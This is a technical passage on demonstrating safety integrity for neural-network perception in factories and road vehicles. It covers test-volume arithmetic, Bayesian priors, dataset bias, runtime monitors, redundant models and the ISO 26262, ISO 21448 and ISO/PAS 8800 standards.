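Ladkin and Littlewood describe two 1993 papers as canonical on the limits of statistical evaluation: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and a paper by Littlewood and Strigini. Both examine how the amount of testing needed grows as the permitted failure rate falls. For aviation, Goldman and Tsotsos give a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for each key aircraft component. Demonstrating this rate at 95 per cent confidence would take three billion failure-free hours, equivalent to a thousand aircraft flying continuously for 342 years. Drawing on the 1993 papers, Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that statistical evaluation alone is rarely sufficient and that it faces significant obstacles from SIL 2 upwards.

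This argument applies to networks as much as to hand-written programs, because it doesn't depend on how the software was made. But a network can process images far faster than they were recorded. If each entry takes five frames and a computer classifies 1,000 frames a second, 30 million entries take less than two days. Obtaining 30 million different entries with reliable labels is the slow and expensive part. That is still impractical for a single machine, but a manufacturer with a thousand cameras in similar factories could do it within a year.

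### What prior confidence buys

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. They express their initial belief about the failure probability as a prior distribution and update it with the test results. The prior is often hard to justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the part of the belief that the evidence supports, then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

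Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that a program never fails, and has no further opinion. The program then handles k demands without a failure. A result by Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, gives the lowest probability that it will also handle the next k. In the worst case, the remaining belief, 1 − θ, is concentrated on a single failure probability p. With u = (1 − p)ᵏ, the probability of another k successes is

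(θ + (1 − θ)u²) / (θ + (1 − θ)u)

which is smallest when u = √θ / (1 + √θ). Its value there is

2√θ / (1 + √θ).

Prior confidence makes a large difference. The probability of another failure-free run is at least 97.4 per cent with θ = 0.9, 82.8 per cent with θ = 0.5 and 48 per cent with θ = 0.1. An assessor who considered every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely would arrive at about 50 per cent after any long run.

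The belief that a program never fails is reasonable for a short program that somebody has proved correct. It makes little sense for an image network, whose developers expect some errors to remain. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes a more suitable kind of prior, a probability θ that the failure rate is below some value. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the camera's rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour and wants to be 95 per cent sure that it is below 10⁻⁶, the SIL 2 limit. In the worst case, the favourable belief sits at exactly 10⁻⁷ and the rest just above 10⁻⁶. The required number of failure-free hours is then

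T = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷)

which is about 830,000 hours instead of three million. (The 19 is the odds that correspond to 95 per cent.) With θ = 0.5, the result is 3.3 million hours, slightly more than the ordinary test requires, so a prior confidence of 50 per cent brings no benefit at all.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that relatively high prior confidence could bring the test mileage required for automated vehicles down to a feasible level. For the camera, though, the assessor would need to be 90 per cent sure that the network is already ten times better than SIL 2 requires. A development record can hardly support that confidence. Experience with very similar networks might, but someone would have to show how similar they are. The assessor also cannot use the same test results both to form the prior and to update it.

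Correlated test outcomes make a failure rate even harder to support. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, applied the conservative method to tests that may depend on one another. They found that if an assessor's confidence before testing is below a certain level, testing is futile because favourable results eventually reduce confidence that the system is good enough. In some scenarios, a run without failures justified less confidence than a run with a few failures.

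This counterintuitive result has a plausible explanation. If successes tend to follow successes, a long unbroken run may only mean that the system has not yet left a favourable period, while a run with some failures at least shows that failures do not persist. Another paper on the method, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), warns that ignoring even the slightest correlation can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence. These are worst cases, and real correlations may have much smaller effects. Still, anyone who claims independence for a camera in one factory, with the same employees every day, should have evidence for it.

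### More images do not remove a bias

Goldman and Tsotsos go further and argue that image data sets can never be large enough. They start from the number of possible images, which is 10⁴⁰⁰ even by a cautious estimate for colour images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, so any test set is a negligible fraction of the total. A random sample of a few thousand can describe an enormous population very well, but most test sets are not random samples.

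For such samples, they use a formula for the mean squared error of the measured accuracy:

MSE = E[ρ²] × ((N − 1) / n) × (1 − n/N) × σ²

N is the number of possible images and n is the number in the test set. σ² is the variance of the model's accuracy from image to image, which is at most 1/4. The most important quantity is ρ, the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model gets it right. For a random sample, ρ is zero on average. It is positive if the collectors favoured easy images, for example because they worked in daylight.

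Their worked example sets E[ρ²] to 0.01 and takes half of all possible images as the test set. The measured accuracy is then off by up to 5 percentage points on average, which is no better than a random sample of 100 images would give. If 10²⁰ images were possible, the test set would need 5 × 10¹⁹ of them.

That last number is misleading. A bound that Goldman and Tsotsos give implies that the correlation can reach 0.1 only if the test set contains about 1 per cent or more of all possible images. A realistic test set contains a far smaller share, so its correlation must be tiny, and holding it at 0.1 overstates the requirement. The size of the bias depends on how the collectors chose the images and hardly at all on how many images exist.

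A larger sample chosen in the same way has the same bias, so the practical point holds. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten, and they note that nobody can estimate ρ from the test set alone. If the people who photographed workers for the camera never visited the night shift, another million daytime photographs will not correct the bias. The claim in Goldman and Tsotsos's title, that readers will never have enough images, is still too pessimistic for a fixed camera that records every entry at its own machine, because nobody selects those images. It is about right for a product sold to factories that its supplier has never seen.

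### When conditions change

Even a perfect sample describes the factory only as it was when the images were taken. Goldman and Tsotsos cite experiments in which researchers built new test sets for the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original collection process. Existing models did much worse on the new images. If accuracy drops even when researchers repeat the same process, it may well drop when a network moves to a different building.

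*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* reports a more encouraging result from 2020. As inputs moved further from the training data, performance declined gradually instead of collapsing, sometimes at a rate comparable to that of humans. This helps a network that has to be right nine times out of ten, but even a gradual decline is too much at the rates that SIL 2 requires. Suppose that new overalls appear in one entry in 10,000 and that the network misses 1 per cent of the people who wear them. This adds 10⁻⁶ misses per entry, ten times the entire limit. At ten entries an hour, the factory would see such a miss about once in 11 years, so its failure record would not reveal the change. An employee who compares current images with the old ones might notice the overalls within a week.

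The Bureau of Indian Standards text distinguishes this kind of change, data drift, from concept drift, in which the correct answer changes. Its example is a minimum safe distance that is no longer valid because someone has sped up the machine. With a faster machine, the camera might have only three frames, instead of five, in which to detect a person. The network and the images are the same, but some entries that counted as successes are now failures. Here the developers can still use the old recordings, scoring them again with the new time limit to count the people the network would now detect too late.

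### Simulation and oversampling

A simulator can render 30 million people entering a factory, with a correct label for every frame. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends simulation for situations that are dangerous or expensive to stage, and requires evidence that the simulated results agree with physical tests. The number of physical tests limits what the simulation can show. Suppose the network behaves the same way in 3,000 real entries and their simulated copies. At 95 per cent confidence, its real and simulated behaviour could still differ in one case in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the camera's limit of 10⁻⁷. The 30 million simulated successes therefore cannot replace 30 million real ones. A simulated miss is more useful, because the developers can try to reproduce it with a real person and a stationary machine.

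Testers can also include rare situations more often than they occur. The technical report considers this appropriate for events that are improbable but have serious consequences, and suggests making their share of the input proportional to risk. A miss rate measured on such a test set is not the miss rate in use, but testers can convert it if they know how common each situation is. The overall rate is

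p = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of entries that belong to situation i, and pᵢ is the probability of a miss in that situation.

Suppose 0.01 per cent of entries involve someone crouching in a coat the colour of the floor, and the developers allow this situation half of the total of 10⁻⁷. The network may then miss one such person in 2,000, which takes about 6,000 failure-free trials to show. Waiting for 6,000 of them to occur naturally would take 60 million entries, so staging them saves a great deal of time. (A network that always misses these people would fail on the first trial, of course.)

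The other 99.99 per cent of entries must meet the other half of the limit, 5 × 10⁻⁸. Because they make up nearly all of the traffic, showing this still takes about 60 million failure-free entries. Oversampling makes it practical to test rare situations but does not reduce the testing needed for common ones. It would be enough only if the developers had some other reason to believe that the network practically never misses an upright person in ordinary clothes. People may find that easy to believe, but this part of the claim applies to the most entries.

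Separate figures also make it easier to update the overall rate when conditions change. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a model of this kind for safety-relevant learned components. It keeps a failure probability for each operating situation and updates these probabilities with test and field data. If the factory issues the floor-coloured coat to everybody, so that people crouch in it on 2 per cent of entries, the developers only need to change that situation's weight. They can then calculate, before the coats arrive, that one miss in 2,000 will contribute 10⁻⁵ to the overall rate, a hundred times the limit. The calculation works only for listed situations, and the weights need evidence as well.

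### What survives retraining

Annex D accepts operating experience only from the identical software version, so a retrained network must accumulate it again from zero. This strictness is reasonable because retraining can undo some of what the network had learned and, according to the technical report, nobody can test the effect of new images on each risk separately.

Still, much of the evidence can be reused if the factory has kept its recordings. The developers can run the new network on them and count its misses. If it detects everyone in 30 million recorded entries, it has passed the same test as its predecessor. Storing five frames from each entry at 100 kilobytes a frame takes about 15 terabytes, which is not much for a manufacturer. This works for the camera because the network's output barely affects how a person walks in before the machine stops. A car's software affects what happens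 next, so a recording of one version's drive only partly shows what another version would have encountered.

However, the recordings must not have influenced the new version. If the old network missed 12 people and the developers added those cases to the training set, a perfect score on them is no longer evidence. The same problem arises more slowly if a team tries 50 versions and releases the one that scores best on the recordings, since part of that score will be luck. Teams can reduce the problem by reserving some recordings for a final test and periodically replacing them with new ones.

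Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper describes two ways to count the old version's operating record directly, both extensions of conservative Bayesian inference for automated vehicles that change over time. The first uses safe operation before a change to support a claim of safety afterwards, assuming that the change was an improvement. The second uses earlier operation to strengthen a claim when data on the new version are scarce. For a network, the assumption of improvement itself needs evidence, because a version that is better on average may be worse at detecting one group of people. The old record is therefore more useful as a reason for moderate prior confidence than as failure-free hours for the new version.

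### Fleet mileage and the perception model

Operators of driverless cars can collect far more experience than a factory can, and the formula applies to miles as well as to hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fatal crashes occur less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without one. A large commercial fleet can drive that far. Salako and Muhammad also mention a proposal to expand a fleet in stages, so that few vehicles are on the road while the evidence is weak and more join as safe miles accumulate.

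If a fleet has driven those 300 million miles at an average of 20 miles an hour, it has driven for 15 million hours, and the 95 per cent bound on fatal crashes is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This bound lies within the PFH band for SIL 2, but it does not justify a supplier's claim of SIL 2 for the network that detects pedestrians, because the record covers the whole vehicle on those roads. When the network misses a pedestrian, the radar may still detect an obstacle, the car may be turning anyway, or the pedestrian may step back.

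If only one missed pedestrian in 1,000 leads to a fatal crash, the same record is compatible with a miss rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 20 times the upper limit for SIL 1. Nobody can calculate the network's miss rate from the crash record without knowing that proportion, which changes if another manufacturer puts the network into a car without radar. The total mileage may also include several software versions, some of which the operator replaced because of their faults.

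Evidence about the network has to come from records of its individual decisions. Salako and Muhammad describe how to collect these records for their intervention component. The operator logs each decision with the software version and the driving conditions, selects the decisions made under one set of conditions, and determines afterwards what the correct decision would have been. This last step is difficult when the car has braked, because a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on their traffic model.

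In their synthetic example, 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions contain two missed dangers and two false alarms. If the decisions were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of missed dangers would be about 1.3 in 10,000 decisions. But a component that decides ten times a second makes 50,000 decisions in 83 minutes, and many of them concern the same few cars ahead. The decisions are therefore not independent, and the real bound is higher. Operators can keep collecting such records after release, which is one use of the safety performance indicators in the autonomous-vehicle standard UL 4600.

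## Monitors, back-ups and redundant models

If nobody can show that a network misses fewer than one person in ten million, a designer can try to build the system so that its safety case doesn't need that proof. Other equipment checks the network or limits what it can do, and the SIL claim covers that equipment. Under Clause 10 of TR 5469, as given in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, an architecture that tolerates a failure is preferable to improving only the quality of the AI. The clause covers the designs below, which designers can combine.

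| Design | Input | Check | Reaction | Basis of the safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor with a back-up | The network's inputs, outputs or internal signals, or the state of the equipment | Are they within known limits? | A simple controller takes over, or the power goes off | The monitor, the switch and the back-up |
| Supervisor | The network's command and current measurements | Is the command in the permitted range? | The supervisor passes on the nearest permitted value | The limits and the device that enforces them |
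| Control barrier function | The network's command and the equipment's position, speed or similar state | Can conventional control still keep the equipment safe? | Conventional control takes over | The physical model, the sensors and the conventional control |
| Vote | The outputs of several models | Do the models agree? | The voter uses the majority output or chooses the safe state | The models rarely failing together |

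In a vote, the learned components still carry the claim. The other designs can leave it entirely with conventional equipment.

### A monitor with a back-up

Suppose a neural network operates the outlet valve in Lundteigen's tank example, and about once every 1,000 hours it closes the valve when doing so could burst the tank. The pressure transmitter, safety controller and inlet valve serve as monitor and back-up. If the pressure exceeds a limit, the controller closes the inlet valve. This equipment works without any information about how the network works.

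A year has 8,760 hours, so the network makes about nine demands a year on the monitor. That is more than one a year, so the PFH column applies. If the monitor fails unnoticed, the next unsafe command arrives after about six weeks on average, so a yearly proof test would usually find the fault too late.

The instrumented function in that example must fail no more than once in 100 years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. The illustrative rates for its three devices add up to 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one dangerous failure in 28 years. That is also in the SIL 1 band, but it exceeds the limit for this tank, so the designer needs better devices or a second inlet valve.

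Using the PFH column keeps the network's error rate out of the calculation. As long as a working monitor stops every unsafe command, the hazardous event cannot happen more often than the monitor fails, however bad the network is. If the monitor misses one kind of unsafe command, the network's error rate matters again. The low-demand column would apply if the network were improved until it gave an unsafe command only once in 10,000 hours, because the monitor would then face 0.88 demands a year. But that calculation would depend on the network's error rate, so the designer would have credited the network, perhaps unintentionally.

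The monitor must also react early enough. If the inlet valve takes ten seconds to close, the pressure limit must allow for ten more seconds of inflow. The Bureau of Indian Standards text likewise states that, in any system with inertia, the safe state must still be reachable when the monitor triggers.

Monitors can watch much more than pressure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists sensor data, context, data flow, and the model's response time and outputs. For the SIL claim, though, a pressure limit has the great advantage of checking the hazard directly, so it works whether the network misread its inputs, received false ones or ran on a faulty chip. A monitor can also be a learned component, such as a smaller network trained on the main one's outputs. The designer then has to justify the monitor's independence, which is difficult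 if it learned from the model it checks.

### Limits on commands

A supervisor leaves the network running but restricts its commands. For example, a network might choose the speed of a robot arm while a conventional supervisor limits it to 250 millimetres per second whenever a gate is open. If the network commands 600, the supervisor passes on 250. The safety claim depends on whether 250 is a safe speed and whether the gate switch and supervisor work. If the permitted range is very narrow, the arm will nearly always move at the limit, so the network will have little effect and could be left out.

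Fixed limits are unsuitable for equipment that responds slowly. A trolley moving towards a fence may be in a permitted position at a permitted speed and still be unable to stop in time. A control barrier function includes the time needed to react. For the trolley, a simple one is

h = d − v² / (2a)

where d is the distance to the fence, v is the speed and a is the deceleration that the brake guarantees. The second term is the stopping distance. At 2 metres per second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the trolley needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 3 metres from the fence, h is 1 metre and the network may command whatever it likes. When h falls to zero, a conventional controller applies the brake.

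This works because h stays constant during full braking. Its rate of change is −v − (v/a) × (dv/dt), which is zero when dv/dt = −a. A trolley that starts with h at or above zero therefore never crosses the fence, and this proof covers every command that the network could give. (A real design would add a margin for delay. A delay of 0.1 seconds at this speed takes up 20 centimetres.)

The proof holds only if the value of a is correct. If oil on the floor halves the deceleration, the trolley needs 4 metres to stop. At a distance of 3 metres it can no longer stop in time, although the calculated h is still 1 metre. The controller also needs a value for d. That is easy to get for a fence, but if a person is in front of the trolley, something has to detect the person first.

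### Several models and a vote

In a vote, several models process the same situation and a conventional voter compares their outputs. For the camera, the voter could stop the machine if any model outputs "person". It could instead require a majority, which reduces false stops. But then a person is at risk if two out of three models miss them.

Some forms of redundancy do not protect against such misses. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists one that repeats a calculation three times and votes on the results. This can correct a brief hardware error, but a network that misses a worker in an image will miss them all three times it processes that image.

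Suppose that two different models each fail on 1 demand in 100, and the function fails only if both do. If their failures are independent, the probability is

0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴

If a tenth of each model's failures are shared, both models fail together on 0.001 of demands for that reason alone. The remaining 0.009 may still coincide by chance, so the total is

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³

This is eleven times worse and moves the figure from the SIL 3 band to the SIL 2 band of the PFD column. A third model barely helps if it shares the same tenth of failures, because the figure still cannot fall below 0.001. Engineers call these shared failures common-cause failures. ASIL decomposition, the ISO 26262 rule for dividing a requirement between redundant elements, also depends on these failures being rare.

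The technical report suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware so that models fail differently. It also allows developers to use verification and simulation to argue that there are no common-cause failures. Simulation may well find shared failures, but showing that they are rare enough for a SIL would take about as much evidence as showing that a single model fails that rarely.

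### How often models fail together

The assumption that models share a tenth of their failures looks optimistic. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested combinations of seven object-detection models on images from a driving simulator. They calculated the average share of objects that every model in a combination either missed or falsely detected, which are errors that voting cannot correct.

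The best pair was FCOS and SSD, two models with quite different designs, which were both wrong on the same 7.1 per cent of objects. YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, two versions of one design, were both wrong on 15.6 per cent. The published results imply that these shared errors made up about 36 per cent of the average error rate for FCOS and SSD, and 77 per cent for the two YOLO models. Even when five models were combined, all five were wrong on the same 4.4 per cent of objects.

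If two models each failed on 1 demand in 100 and shared half of their failures, they would fail together on about 1 demand in 200, so the second model would only halve the probability of failure. The models in the simulator were wrong on roughly a fifth of objects, and much better models may share a different proportion of their failures. That proportion wouldn't necessarily be lower, because the cases that remain after developers have corrected the easy errors may be hard for any model.

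*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) points to one cause of shared errors. It tested several pedestrian detectors trained on the same collection of street images. Hiding a lower-body joint such as a knee raised the miss rate by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for an upper-body joint and 5 for a part of the head. The detectors also missed people more often when their legs were aligned. A worker standing behind a pallet is therefore difficult for all of the detectors to see, and combining their outputs by vote does not remove that difficulty.

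Research on language models has found similar effects. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on one collection of tests and 60 per cent on another, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). The errors of more accurate models were more correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

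Disagreement between models also reveals only some of their errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examined probes, small classifiers that judge from a language model's internal signals whether a statement is true. Between pairs of probes, disagreement exposed only about 40 per cent of the better probe's errors. None of these language tasks resembles detecting people in a factory, but the results do not support a designer's hope that better models will automatically be more independent.

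### How well monitors catch a network's errors

An out-of-distribution detector is a monitor that raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. For the camera, it might react to fog or to clothing that never appeared in training. However, the detector does not reliably identify wrong outputs, because the network may correctly detect a worker in unfamiliar overalls and miss a crouching worker in an image that looks ordinary.

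Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, measured how much this matters for detecting people. They ran the detector YOLOv8 on everyday photographs and tested whether a monitor could identify the images in which it had missed someone. They measured the probability that a monitor gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen image with a miss than to one without. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and three established out-of-distribution methods scored between 52 and 54 per cent.

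The researchers then trained a monitor on the detector's misses. It compares the detector's internal signals with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and raises an alarm if they do not match. This monitor scored 92.9 per cent, a large improvement. With the monitor's false-alarm rate set to 5 per cent, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the images the monitor accepted, up from 64.3 per cent. The photographs are harder than a fixed view of one machine, but the detector still missed about 15 per cent of the people in accepted images, far more than one in ten million. The monitor is itself a learned component, so it needs its own evidence.

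*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combined three monitors for a network that locates the runway during landing. One checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the intended range, another checked simple image properties such as brightness, and the third examined the network's internal signals. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images. Together, the monitors caught about half of these errors, but they also rejected images that the network had handled correctly, and these false alarms made up 31 per cent of the whole test set.

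The monitors accepted 59 per cent of all images, and the network was wrong on 10.5 per cent of all images without the monitors detecting the error. The network's error rate on accepted images was therefore 17.7 per cent, only slightly lower than with no monitors.

The monitors did better on deliberately damaged images. On images with heavy artificial noise, the brightness-type monitor caught every error because it rejected every image. Rejecting them all is acceptable if such images are rare and the system can safely do without them. For the factory camera, such a monitor could detect a dirty lens or a failed lamp and stop the machine.

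Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain why more training may not solve the problem in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A common detector based on the network's internal signals scored 53.7 per cent, again close to guessing. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its signals for the two largely overlapped. Detectors based on confidence fail if the network is confidently wrong. If the camera network responds to a floor-coloured coat as it does to an empty floor, its signals and confidence may both look normal.

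A developer can test a monitor on unfamiliar images kept out of training, but the result applies in operation only if those images are typical of the unfamiliar ones the system will encounter. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that nobody can check this assumption before the system is in use. It recommends that systems act more cautiously when perception is uncertain, for example by slowing down. Slowing a machine loses less production than stopping it, so a factory could tolerate more false alarms. This caution doesn't help when the system misses something and shows no sign of uncertainty.

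### When recognising a person is the safety function

The tank's monitor works because the danger depends on pressure, which is easy to measure. A monitor for the camera would have to detect people the network misses. If a simple conventional program could do this reliably, the designer could use it instead of the network. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to deep networks.

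A good back-up does not solve this problem. The machine's safe state is standing still, and the contactors can bring it there very reliably, but nothing triggers them when the network misses a person. Conventional checks can detect a frozen image, a lost signal or a dark lens, but they can't support the claim that the system recognises people. The network therefore needs a share of the permitted failure rate, as Braband and Schäbe propose, and all the evidence that this requires.

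The same applies to a supervisor or a barrier function whose limits depend on where people are. The arithmetic in the trolley example is conventional and easy to verify, but if a network supplies the distance to a person and misses someone, the calculated h is too large and the brake engages too late.

### A second sensor and its false stops

The best solution is a device that does not have to recognise people. A laser scanner can check whether anything has entered an area, and a pressure-sensitive mat reacts to weight. If such a device meets SIL 2 on its own, the network can stay advisory.

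How much production time is lost depends on what else enters the area. If a conveyor brings in ten pallets an hour, a scanner that reacts to every object stops the machine ten times an hour. If each restart takes a minute, the factory loses a sixth of its production time. Letting the network override the scanner when it detects only a pallet would avoid these stops, but it would also put the network back in the safety function, because the machine would keep running if the network failed to detect a worker walking beside the pallet. The second sensor is a practical solution where mostly people enter, or where the factory can keep pallets out by changing the layout.

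Two sensors that both have to recognise objects are less independent than their different physics suggests. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, on 187,544 objects around cars. Within 10 metres, the camera system missed 18.7 per cent of objects and the lidar system missed 15.6 per cent. If these misses were independent, 2.9 per cent of objects would be missed by both systems, but the actual figure was 5.2 per cent. Over all distances, 37.1 per cent of pedestrians were missed by both, though many of the objects in the data were far away.

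Both systems used neural networks to interpret their data, which may explain some of the shared misses. The lidar system still found many objects that the camera system missed, so a different physical principle is clearly useful. However, Cao and colleagues counted only misses, and a system that stops whenever either sensor reports something will also stop for the false alarms of both.

A designer might also combine a weaker scanner with the network and credit the network with only a small part of the risk reduction. Suppose that the scanner fails dangerously and unnoticed at 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is ten times too often for SIL 2. A network that detects nine people out of ten would not supply the missing factor of ten, because ten people enter every hour. Once the scanner has failed, the network alone has to detect each of them, and on average it will miss somebody within about an hour.

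The factor of ten applies only if the machine stops whenever the network reports a person and the scanner doesn't, and stays stopped until somebody has tested the scanner. The network then has one chance to detect a person and so reveal the scanner's fault. It fails one time in ten, so the rate of missed people falls to 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is exactly the SIL 2 limit, so a real design would have to do slightly better. The network's misses must also be unrelated to the scanner's failures. Under the rule Reeve explains, the network needs a systematic capability of at least SC 1 for the combination to reach SC 2.

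In this arrangement, each false detection looks like a failed scanner, so staff have to test the scanner. If the network falsely detects a person in the empty area once every eight hours, and the scanner really fails about once in 11 years, staff would test a working scanner 12,500 times for every broken one. They may well start resetting the machine without a test, which would remove the factor of ten.

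## Road vehicles under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

A car's automatic braking system for pedestrians does much the same job as the factory camera, but its manufacturer cannot control the lighting, what pedestrians wear or who steps into the road. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in such a system, and ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but not well enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI.

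### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). Exposure describes how common the driving situation is, and controllability describes how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm. A table converts the ratings into an ASIL, and adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower sums mean QM (quality management), for which ordinary good practice is enough.

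Suppose failures of an emergency braking system have the highest ratings for severity (S3) and exposure (E4). If the system fails to brake for a pedestrian, an attentive driver can usually still brake (C1), so the sum is 8 and preventing this failure requires ASIL B. If it brakes hard for no reason, the driver can do very little (C3), so preventing that failure requires ASIL D. In a car without a driver, failing to brake would also be C3 and therefore require ASIL D. The same network may therefore have to meet different ASILs in different vehicles.

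ISO 26262 sets target rates for random hardware failures of below 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour at ASIL B and C, but it sets none for software. It also has a gap that matters for cameras. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) points out that the standard does not account for a component that is unable to make sense of its surroundings.

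ISO 21448 fills that gap by addressing the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, summarises as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can be in the specification or in the equipment's performance, and it causes harm only when a triggering condition, such as low sun, occurs. Engineers look for hazardous scenarios, including previously unknown ones, and modify the function until the remaining risk is acceptable.

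A car can therefore miss a pedestrian for reasons that fall under different standards.

| Cause | Example | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware fault | A memory cell fails and changes one of the network's parameters | ISO 26262 |
| Classic systematic fault | A programmer swaps two colour channels when preparing the images | ISO 26262 |
| Insufficient specification | The requirements cover only people who are standing | ISO 21448 |
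| Insufficient performance | The network misses a person half hidden by a parked car | ISO 21448 |

IEC 61508 would treat everything below the first row as systematic failure. In cars the distinction matters in practice, because ASILs grade protection against malfunctions and ISO 21448 has no integrity levels. A developer who follows ISO 21448 sets a criterion for acceptable risk and shows that the function meets it.

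### What PAS 8800 covers

A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full International Standard. According to its scope, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", meaning outputs that are not good enough even though nothing is broken. It also covers how AI outside the vehicle, such as a roadside camera that detects objects, affects the vehicle, but not how that AI is developed. It gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI methods.

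ISO/PAS 8800 covers some AI functions that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, because ISO 21448 concerns functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings. PAS 8800 adapts some ideas from TR 5469 but does not use its technology classes and usage levels. Its guidance is relevant wherever safety requirements can foreseeably apply to the AI, which corresponds to TR 5469's usage levels A1, A2 and C. It can therefore apply to an advisory model that affects safety indirectly.

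Most of ISO/PAS 8800 concerns machine learning in general rather than particular methods, which leaves gaps for newer ones. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles, using delayed steering as its hazardous event. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models, and notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment.

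### From missed stop signs to a limit for the model

Hazard analysis is outside the scope of PAS 8800. Engineers carry it out for the whole vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, then assign the resulting safety requirements to the "AI system", which consists of the trained model and the components around it. The AI developers then refine these requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), they also draw on the definition of possible inputs, safety analyses and insufficiencies found in operation.

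Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for the British standards body BSI. A camera and a network detect road signs for an automated car. The vehicle analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs the car is likely to pass gives the permissible probability of missing one. The engineers then consider the frame rate, the braking distance and how many detections the car's decision software needs, and arrive at three requirements:

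- The network must detect stop signs correctly in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- It must not report a stop sign where there is none. The wording is ambiguous, but it presumably allows a false detection in up to 1 per cent of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The step from signs to frames is the weak point, for the same reason as with the factory camera. Suppose a car passes 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles and may miss one of them. A network that misses one sign in 20 in every frame, perhaps because branches hide it, and detects the rest in every frame would meet the 95 per cent requirement but miss ten signs per 1,000 miles, ten times the permitted number. The false-detection limit also depends on other equipment. At ten frames a second, a 1 per cent limit allows false detections in 360 frames an hour, so the decision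 software has to filter out nearly all of them, for example by comparing detections with a map.

Hawkins then converts the three requirements into one that developers can test, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. It makes models easy to compare, but a model that misses more signs can still meet the threshold if it makes fewer false detections. Hawkins therefore requires a justification that meeting the threshold satisfies all three requirements. The model must also meet the threshold across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage.

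### Data, testing and use on the road

PAS 8800 requires developers to analyse the data set for insufficiencies that could violate a safety requirement, specify countermeasures, and trace each data requirement to a safety requirement. They must also plan to revise the data when problems appear in operation.

In Hawkins's example, the developers have about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign from German roads and want to use the network in the United Kingdom. They remove signs that British roads do not have, merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. They also add synthetic images because the set contains too little heavy rain. These steps are sensible, but they show how much judgement a requirement worded with "shall" still allows. One data requirement calls for an equal number of samples of every sign in the British regulations, and merging the rare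 classes satisfies it only loosely.

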